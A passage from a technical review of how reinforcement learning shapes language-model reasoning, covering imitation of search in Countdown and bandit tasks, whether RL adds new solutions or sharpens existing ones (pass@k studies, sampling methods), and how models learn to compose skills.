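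To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown attempts that showed chosen habits. They fine-tuned Llama on these attempts before starting RL, and Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama ended at 30% to 35%, about the same as with no fine-tuning, so the extra length of the examples did not cause the improvement.

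They also fine-tuned Llama only on attempts that showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. After RL, it was as accurate as when it was fine-tuned on correct examples. Llama therefore only needed to learn from the examples a way of working that sometimes led to a correct solution, since RL could then reward the successful attempts. If this carries over to software, a log in which an engineer tries three repairs and never fixes the invoice could still be useful training data.

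When the examples contained all four habits, backtracking and verification became more common during RL and the other two became less common. Early in training, Qwen explained in words why a result was too high, but later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer.

The examples from Claude were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. Backtracking and verification were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. They selected documents that showed these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After RL, Llama again did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on similar text without the habits improved little. Next-token training on suitable text was therefore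 enough to prepare Llama for RL, but Llama learned to play Countdown well during RL.

### Exploring and exploiting in bandits

Searching is hard to separate from arithmetic in Countdown, whereas bandit problems require almost nothing except exploring and then using the results. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a main version with five arms. The best arm gives a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The player sees only the result of the arm it chose, so it can't find the best arm without trying several of them repeatedly.

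The obvious strategy of trying each arm once and then always choosing the one with the highest average reward often fails. There is a 40% chance that the best arm gives no reward on its first trial, and an 87% chance that at least one of the other four does give one. Both happen about 35% of the time. The best arm then has an average of zero, and the player never tries it again because the average of any arm that has given a reward stays above zero.

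UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", avoids this by choosing the arm $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_t(a) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for arms the player has tried less often. Here $t$ is the number of rounds, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has chosen the arm, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is 1 and 100 rounds have passed, an arm that gave a reward on 30 of 50 trials scores 0.90, and an arm that gave a reward on one of four trials scores 1.32, so UCB tries the second arm again. With more trials, the bonuses shrink and UCB settles on the best arm. Some developers add a similar bonus to the reward when they train agents with RL.

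Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts and no further training. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60% of runs of 500 rounds. With some other prompts, it kept choosing all the arms about equally often, regardless of their results. The only setup that worked well used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason in writing, and a summary of each arm's results in place of the list of past rounds. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 never chose the best arm during the second half in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the list, compared with 47% for always choosing the arm with the highest average.

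GPT-4 could explore sensibly when a program summarised the results of its earlier choices. Such a summary is easy to produce for a bandit problem with five arms, but harder for a task like repairing software, where an agent rarely faces the same choice twice.

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, to predict UCB's choices. The paper tested it on 16 kinds of bandit with different numbers of arms and patterns of reward. A model's win rate in the table is the share of its comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward.

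| Model and method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Flash, with a list of past rounds | 27.7% |
| Flash, with a summary for each arm | 34.8% |
| Pro, with a list of past rounds | 45.5% |
| Pro, with a summary for each arm | 60.0% |
| Flash, fine-tuned on UCB's choices, with a list | 65.6% |
| UCB itself | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning Flash to imitate UCB made it better than the larger Pro, though still much worse than UCB. Before fine-tuning, Flash hardly learned during a run. With summaries, it had chosen the best arm 9.3% of the time after 100 rounds and 10.7% after 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 33% to 65%. Putting a few examples of UCB's play in the prompt instead gave mixed results and made Pro worse.

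RL can also improve exploration. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in how language models make decisions: they settle too early on an option that has given a reward, favour actions that appear often in their context, and fail to act on what they know. The paper reports that after RL training on their own written reasoning, models explored more and acted on their knowledge more often, in bandits and in noughts and crosses. This shows that demonstrations of exploration aren't strictly necessary, though the models' pretraining data included text about exploration.

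*When Greedy Wins* (2025) directly compares SFT on expert play, such as UCB's, with RL using several different rewards. Both improved the base model and still worked in runs six times longer than those in training. RL transferred more reliably to other families of bandit. But training also made the models more likely to seek short-term reward, which can reduce their total reward in the long run, so a higher average score in training doesn't guarantee better exploration.

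All these experiments used old models. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still treats bandits as a minimal test of new exploration methods, but there appear to be no public bandit results for the leading models of 2026. GPT-4's failures are weak evidence about current agents, which have had far more RL.

### Transfer to unfamiliar problems

How much imitated search is worth depends on where the examples came from and how different the new problems are.

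| Study | Source of the searching | New problems in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues | RL agents, and UCB for the bandit | New goals, and rewards on different arms |
| Lampinen and colleagues, causal task | An expert that experiments in a fixed order | Causal links and sets of variables absent from training |
| Gandhi and colleagues, 2024 | 12 search strategies | New numbers and new targets in Countdown |
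| Gandhi and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or mathematical web pages | Countdown, after RL on Countdown |
| Nie and colleagues | UCB | Bandits with more arms and smaller differences |

Imitated search transfers well to new problems of the same kind. When Nie and colleagues trained Flash only on easy bandits with five arms, its win rate on hard bandits with 20 arms was 48%, compared with 34% for the original model with summaries. There is much less evidence of transfer between different kinds of problem, which Gandhi and colleagues left as an open question in 2024. The closest evidence is that training on mathematical web pages prepared Llama for a game the pages were not about, but Llama also needed RL on that game. An agent that learned from engineers' failed repairs in one web shop would probably search better in another shop's code, but it is much less clear that it would search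 better for the cause of a failed chemistry experiment.

It is also unclear whether RL transfers better than imitation. *When Greedy Wins* favours RL, while Laskin and colleagues' reversed bandit favours imitation. The two studies used different kinds of network and trained them to imitate different things, so the type of example may matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

### When RL wrote the examples

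Laskin and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to search competently without receiving RL itself. But most of their examples came from RL agents, so the results can't show that competent search would exist without RL. In the other experiments, UCB, the Countdown programs and Lampinen's expert all followed procedures that people had designed, so the search a model imitates doesn't have to come from training with rewards.

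This conclusion depends on what counts as RL. Silver and Sutton's broad definition would include UCB and perhaps an engineer testing three repairs, so nearly every useful record of searching would come from RL of some kind. Even so, these experiments show that the model's own weights don't have to be trained on rewards if good records of searching exist.

Records of searching are scarce for many tasks. Programmers can write a good search program for a bandit problem in a few lines, but nobody knows how to write one that repairs arbitrary software. For tasks like this, the records have to come from people who kept their failed attempts or from models that can already search. People rarely publish their failures in full, and their mistakes may differ from the model's own mistakes, which RL trains on directly.

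## Does reinforcement learning add solutions or make existing ones more likely?

RL rewards only solutions the model can already produce, but rewards on one problem also change how the model approaches others. Training could therefore lead it to solutions it would never have sampled before. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after RL and comparing which problems they solve.

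### Many attempts before and after training

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics, programming and questions about diagrams. For mathematics, they compared pretrained models with versions that other teams had trained with RL and released. These were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion. The mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition. For programming, they tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and for diagrams, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images.

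On the larger mathematics benchmarks, the models usually had 128 attempts per problem, and on the small competition sets 1,024. The base and RL-trained versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples. This should have favoured the RL-trained versions, because base models often write badly formatted or meaningless text when they have no example to follow.

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. Two RL-trained models known for strong AIME results had a large lead on the first attempt, but they also fell behind their base models with enough attempts. The programming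 and diagram tests showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the model's results on 821 similar problems it had not trained on, and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Model | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
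| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps of RL, the model's success rate on a single attempt at the competition problems had more than doubled, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts had fallen only from 69.1% to 68.3%, or by about seven problems. On MATH500, the trained model did slightly better than the untrained one. Models trained with five other RL algorithms could solve between 67.0% and 69.7% of the competition problems. Only longer training clearly reduced the number of problems the model could solve, by about 43 after 450 steps. These figures are stronger evidence that RL added few solutions than that it always removes some.

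Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how training can raise a model's average success on single attempts but reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. RL maximises the average reward, so it can favour large gains on some problems even if the model stops solving others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Its average on single attempts rises from 10% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it now solves one instead of two.

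The narrowing is partly due to a loss of variety in the trained model's output. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems when given many attempts at each, but still fewer than the base model. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped slightly.

After RL, the models solved almost no problems that they had not solved before. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a run of 51 programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after it. Only one of the 20 was new, and that could easily be due to chance.

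### What distillation added

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model. DeepSeek's developers had made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the original at every number of attempts. A version of the same Qwen model that another team had trained with RL did not extend the range of solvable problems in this way. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning, while RL draws on those the model already has.

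This is a fair comparison of two ways to improve a small model, but not of imitation and reward in general, because the distilled model learned from a much stronger teacher that was itself trained with RL, while the RL-trained model had no teacher.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods. They suggest that pretraining makes a first reward possible but also restricts exploration, because attempts that depart far from familiar text usually become nonsense and earn no reward. They recommend better exploration, larger-scale training and tasks in which the model interacts with an environment over several turns. They leave open whether more RL would eventually enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot.

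### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With many attempts, a model can also get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model might therefore overtake its RL-trained version at high $k$ through lucky guesses rather than better mathematical reasoning.

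Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing by reading their solutions. For problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they looked for at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On GSM8K, they found one for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any written reasoning, which left 18. The base model still overtook the RL-trained model on these 18 when both were given many attempts. Among the rarely solved problems, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, not counting a seventh that was unclear because the solution skipped steps, and the RL-trained model had it for four of six. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

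Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion by checking reasoning on a larger scale. They propose a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge the reasoning, and confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

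They applied the measure to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested on the AIME. The base model caught up at a moderately large number of attempts when only the answer counted, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 when the reasoning had to be correct too. So the base model caught up at least partly through right answers with faulty reasoning.

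How much of a base model's reasoning counts as correct depends on the judge's standard. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be accurate and complete, so a sound solution that leaves out steps can fail. Base models may leave out more steps because they haven't been trained to set out a solution. Yue and colleagues were more lenient in their manual checks, but they checked only a few dozen problems and used a smaller model.

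Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group of rollouts the average advantages approach

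$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly, and correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, while incorrect reasoning does so 10% of the time. Attempts with correct reasoning then get an average advantage of about +1.46, and the others about −0.36. As long as correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to give the right answer, training on average makes correct reasoning more common.

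The theorem doesn't explain how a model could gain reasoning it lacks, because if $p_c$ is zero for a problem, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The proof also concerns averages, so a flawed method that usually gives the right answer can still earn a positive advantage. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues against relying on answer-based rewards to produce sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues' results show that pass@k can understate what RL improves, but a model that reasons soundly more often may still be using reasoning that its base model could produce.

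### Better sampling without training

If RL mainly makes existing solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method that needs no training, no example solutions and no program to check answers. It draws whole texts $x$ from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

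$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to a complete text, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1. Texts that were already likely become more likely relative to the rest. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the theorem.)

Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, which is different from sharpening the probabilities of complete solutions. Suppose the coding agent begins with the rounding code in 40% of attempts and always continues in the same way. In the other 60%, it begins with the discount and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each of those complete repairs has a probability of 20%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first move and rescales them to sum to 1, so the agent begins with the rounding code 31% of the time. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the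 complete repairs instead raises that to 57%, because this method favours a first move that leads to one likely solution over a move that leads to several less likely ones.

No one can calculate $p_\alpha$ for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. The base model writes a block of text. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares how likely the base model finds the two versions. It keeps the new version, $x'$, in place of the old one, $x$, with probability

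$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

The factor $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Including it prevents the method from favouring texts just because it proposes them often. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block. Karan and Du used an $\alpha$ of 4 and compared the results with GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved in one attempt.

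| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, the method closed about 86% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone closed 54% to 67% of it, so comparing GRPO with ordinary sampling from the base model makes RL's contribution look much larger than it is. The method also kept the base model's variety. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved more MATH500 problems than GRPO at every number of attempts above one, and about as many as the base model when the number of attempts was large.

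On a set of short programming problems, the method beat GRPO for all three models. This is weaker evidence, because the RL training had covered only mathematics. The largest difference, about 60 points, was for Phi, a small Microsoft model that GRPO had made worse at programming.

The results suggest that sharpening accounts for most of RL's gain on problems like those in MATH500. The base model's most likely solutions to such problems are usually correct, so the sampler needs no outside check. If the agent's most likely repair were wrong, this method would choose it even more often, while RL could learn from the failed test. The method also writes about nine times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling, whereas RL needs extra compute only during training.

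### Old skills used at the right time

RL and better sampling may change a model in different ways even when they lead to similar scores. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of nine reasoning models with those of their base models. Four of the reasoning models came from RL, four from distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, from a combination of imitation and RL.

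The researchers first used patterns in each reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences it wrote into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then searched for a direction in the base model's activity that would lead the base model to take that kind of step. Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes every word of the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two disagree about the next token, the program uses the reasoning model's activity to determine which kind of step is due, then pushes the base model's activity in the direction for that step.

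If the base model has the skills and only fails to use them at the right time, the hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues report that on three sets of mathematics problems, hybrids made from RL-trained models closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on average, while the other hybrids closed about 11%. The 11% average matches the published scores only if it includes QwQ-32B. The RL hybrids needed a push on only 5% to 12% of tokens, and most of the benefit disappeared when the program chose the kind of step at random.

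The clearest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, because Venhoff and colleagues had both an RL-trained and a distilled version of it. On MATH500, the base model solved about 61% of problems, and the two trained versions solved 96% and 98%. The hybrid with the RL-trained version solved 82%, and the one with the distilled version solved 66%. This supports their conclusion that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation changes the skills themselves.

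However, the hybrids of RL-trained models with 7 or 32 billion parameters recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder problem sets, below the average of 76%. The rest of the gap could be due to skills that RL added or improved, or to a limitation of the method. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their search for directions may also have missed skills in the distilled models that the base model shares. Moreover, the hybrid depends on the trained model for guidance throughout the solution, and choosing when to check a result or give up an approach is a large part of being able to search.

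### Twenty steps at 10% each

Other experiments have found problems that models solve only after RL. Wen and colleagues mention one group that measured gains in pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. *ProRL*, a 2025 Nvidia paper, makes the strongest claim. It reports that the trained model solved some problems on which the base model failed however many attempts it had, although pass@k fell on other problems. The team trained for longer because they suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks.

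The curves in *ProRL* stop at 256 attempts, and failing every time in 256 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. But even if the rate was far lower, the trained model might not have learned any new kind of step. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete solution is

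$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

At a million attempts a second, it would take about two million years to have an even chance of seeing one success. If RL raises each step to 95%, the chance becomes

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

After RL, the model succeeds in about one attempt in three. The base model could already produce every step, and RL made each one about ten times as likely. Before RL, though, the whole solution was too unlikely for any experimenter to have sampled it.

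The effect depends on the number of steps, as the table shows for the same change from 10% to 95%.

| Uncertain steps | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | After RL, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 99% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 64% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 77% |
| 20 | $10^{-20}$ | effectively 0% | 36% |

An experimenter who allows 1,024 attempts at a problem will probably conclude that RL added nothing if the problem has three uncertain steps, but will almost certainly record it as newly solvable if it has five. The findings of Yue and colleagues and of *ProRL* may therefore both be correct. Base models often succeed on competition mathematics, which suggests that few of those problems require many steps where the model is likely to go wrong.

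The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and real steps often aren't. A model that begins an attempt carefully may continue carefully. If one attempt in a thousand is careful and gets each step right 95% of the time, the base model solves the twenty-step problem in about 0.036% of attempts, so it has a 31% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Its average success rate per step would still be close to 10%. RL would then only have to make careful attempts more common, so researchers can't conclude from the success rates for individual steps that the base model is unable to produce a whole solution.

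Long solutions also weaken another piece of evidence from Yue and colleagues. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, on the RL-trained model's answers. It was no higher than on the base model's own most typical answers. But because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are unlikely. If the base model gives 20 decisive tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 10% each and the rest 95% each, the perplexity is 1.10, compared with 1.05 if every token had a probability of 95%. Yet the base model would almost never generate all 20 decisive tokens.

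Wang and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that RL does create new abilities. In their example, a model that succeeds at each of five steps 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, and raising the rate for each step to 70% increases this to 17%. They treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate at which 128 attempts could plausibly all fail. This threshold makes it too easy to count an ability as new. At a rate of 0.24%, a base model has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so Yue and colleagues would probably have counted the problem as already solvable.

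Their argument is much stronger for the twenty-step problem, which the base model wouldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts. Like the earlier chain of five familiar moves, the solution is beyond the reach of sampling even though the model already has every basic step it needs. Calling such a solution "newly reachable" is clearer than calling it "new", as is stating how many attempts the base model had. Reachability matters most when assessing what a model can now do or what harm it could cause, while the individual steps matter more when tracing where its skills came from. In this example, those steps came from pretraining.

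RL also can't reach such a solution by training on that problem alone, because at a success rate of $10^{-20}$ practically no rollout will receive the reward. The model has to improve at the steps on shorter problems first and then combine them. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments on composition.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these results come from small or medium-sized open models. Karan and Du used models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The models in the studies by Wen, Venhoff and their colleagues, and in the original paper by Yue and colleagues, had at most 32 billion.

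In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which Mistral released in June 2025. They describe Magistral as a pure RLVR model with reasoning close to the best of its time, and report that their conclusion held. They still limited their summary to current RLVR in the open-source community.

No one appears to have published such a comparison for the leading models of 2026. It would require access to the model before RL, which companies rarely give, and hundreds of attempts on problems hard enough that neither version solves nearly all of them. The tests so far also mainly use problems that a model answers in a single turn. An agent repairing software may have to get dozens of dependent steps right, so its work could be closer to the twenty-step problem than to competition mathematics.

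## When does reinforcement learning build new skills from old ones?

A model that learns through RL to join two steps might then join three or four, and eventually reach solutions as long as the twenty-step one. To test this, researchers need to know which steps the model could already perform and which combinations it had seen. Nobody knows this for competition mathematics, because the pretraining text is too large to check. Researchers therefore invent tasks with arbitrary rules, so that they can control what the model learns before RL begins.

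### Two functions and their composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model couldn't guess what they do. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. Llama wrote worked answers with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definition and fine-tuned Llama on the correct answers, so that it had to learn what each function does.

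The second stage trained Llama on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), which apply func_16 first and then func_2 to the result. Llama got a reward of 1 if the final string was correct and 0 otherwise. The training pairs used only some of the functions. The test combined the others, which Llama had learned individually but not combined in this stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
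|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on combinations of them. RL on pairs also improved accuracy on longer chains, which Llama had not been trained on. Before RL on pairs, Llama's most common mistake on three-function problems was to work out only one function. Afterwards it never made this mistake, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in working out a single function.

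Llama still got worse as the chains got longer. Its 64% accuracy on two-function problems would correspond to about 80% per function if the errors were independent. At that rate, Llama would solve 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems, but Yuan and colleagues measured only 27% and 15%. Some functions lengthen the string, which may make the later steps harder.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts. On one- and two-function problems, the model without RL caught up as attempts increased, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found RL did little to expand models' abilities at least partly because they used problems that base models could already solve when given many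 attempts.

The longer chains are new in that they were hard to reach by sampling, but they are built from functions Llama had already learned. Llama could also solve many of the pairs before RL, given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reward from the start.

The ability to combine steps also carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues taught a copy of Llama the basic skills of Countdown as well as the string functions, then trained it with RL only on strings. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles was 17% before RL, 20% after RL on single functions, and 35% after RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs. A model given the same RL but no Countdown training failed the puzzles completely.

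### Rewarded attempts and demonstrations

Yuan and colleagues conclude that next-token training on the same data does not teach composition. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the fine-tuned model learned from its own correct answers and nobody showed it how to combine functions correctly. Like STaR, this method (rejection fine-tuning) is close to the simplest form of RL. Unlike the RL they used, it collects many answers before each round of training and ignores the failures.

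Next-token training alone can teach composition from demonstrations in a similar task. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a transformer trained on step-by-step examples of 30 to 100 combinations of five functions handled 3,125 unseen combinations almost perfectly. A transformer that had seen only single functions could not combine them. The test was probably easier than Yuan and colleagues' because the functions in each unseen combination would have appeared in the demonstrated ones.

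RL also outperforms rejection fine-tuning when researchers control the pretraining. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, researchers pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first but levelled off. The RL-trained model went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. So a model can learn to combine steps from rewards alone, but it can also learn this from good demonstrations.

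### Practising the parts

Practising each skill separately doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them, even with RL. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, models often scored above 69% on individual skills after RL, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two of those skills together. A coding agent that practises reading error logs and editing tax code separately may therefore not learn to choose its edit based on what the log contains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks does carry over to the individual skills.

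*Composition-RL* (2026) tests this idea on ordinary mathematics problems, joined in pairs so that the answer to the first supplies a number needed for the second. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters trained on these pairs and then attempted chains of three. The smallest model solved 69% of the chains, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. The largest solved 78%, compared with 58%. These results suggest that the effect isn't limited to invented strings, though some of the gain may come from familiarity with how the problems are joined.

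### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Llama knew every function before it practised combining them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested whether a model needs to learn all the parts first. They invented biographies, had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise some of the facts, and gave other facts only in the prompt. For example, the model might have to name the occupation of a new chief editor's business partner by finding the editor's name in the prompt and recalling the rest from memory.

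One version of the model learned the two skills separately, from questions that needed either memory or the prompt, but never both. Another learned directly from mixed questions, which needed both. The table shows each version's accuracy on mixed questions before any RL.

| SFT data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an untrained relation |
|---|---|---|---|
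| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Mixed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The 18% figure is uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives about 8% for what seems to be the same test. Either way, the model trained on mixed questions did very well on familiar chains and badly on chains that included a relation it had not practised.

RL on 12,800 mixed questions nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned the two skills separately. Models that had learned only one of the skills benefited much less. When Cheng and colleagues continued SFT on the same questions instead, the resulting model did best on familiar chains, but the RL-trained model scored more than twice as high on chains with an untrained relation.

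The RL-trained model also kept its lead over its starting point with up to 512 attempts. When RL began from the model trained on mixed questions, the lead had almost disappeared by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL creates new skills only if the model has first mastered the parts. But their model could already answer a quarter to a third of the mixed questions before RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL would work if the model had never combined the parts successfully.

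### Knowing when to use a pattern

A longer chain may require only more repetitions of a familiar procedure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated such repetition from the ability to arrange familiar steps in a new way. They used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Within 32 attempts, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

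To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed the pattern $A/B + C$ (for example, $8/4 + 5 = 7$) from the training puzzles, along with the four-number patterns built from it. The smallest model still learned to use the missing patterns. Before RL, it could already write expressions of the form $A/B + C$, but it almost never used the pattern on puzzles it would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. RL therefore taught the model when to use the pattern, much as Venhoff and colleagues found for habits such as checking a result.

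The arrangement of the steps affected how well the models learned them. Patterns such as $A/(B - C/D)$ were especially hard, probably because the model has to write "A divided by" before it has written the expression in brackets. The smallest model was correct 61% of the time when it divided one number by a three-number expression, 77% when it divided a three-number expression by one number, and 88% when it divided one two-number expression by another. The largest model was correct 80%, 83% and 91% of the time. Models trained with SFT learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzles alone.

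### When the reward favours the wrong step

Even if a model has every skill it needs and sometimes succeeds, RL may lead it away from the best solution. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that chooses one of several fixed operations at each step. The effect of training on a choice depends on the ratio

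$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model makes this choice})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it makes another choice})}$$

On average, RL makes the choice more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The ratio depends on what the model tends to do at the other steps, so the same choice can help one model and hurt another.

Their smallest example of failure can be restated as an invoice problem. Suppose a full repair needs two edits, one to how the shop stores prices and one to how it rounds them. With both edits, the test always passes. With neither, it passes for half of the invoices, and with only one, it always fails. If the agent makes each edit independently with probability $p$, an attempt with the first edit passes with probability $p$. An attempt without it passes only if the agent also leaves out the second edit and the invoice is one of the lucky half,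 so

$$\rho = \frac{p}{(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

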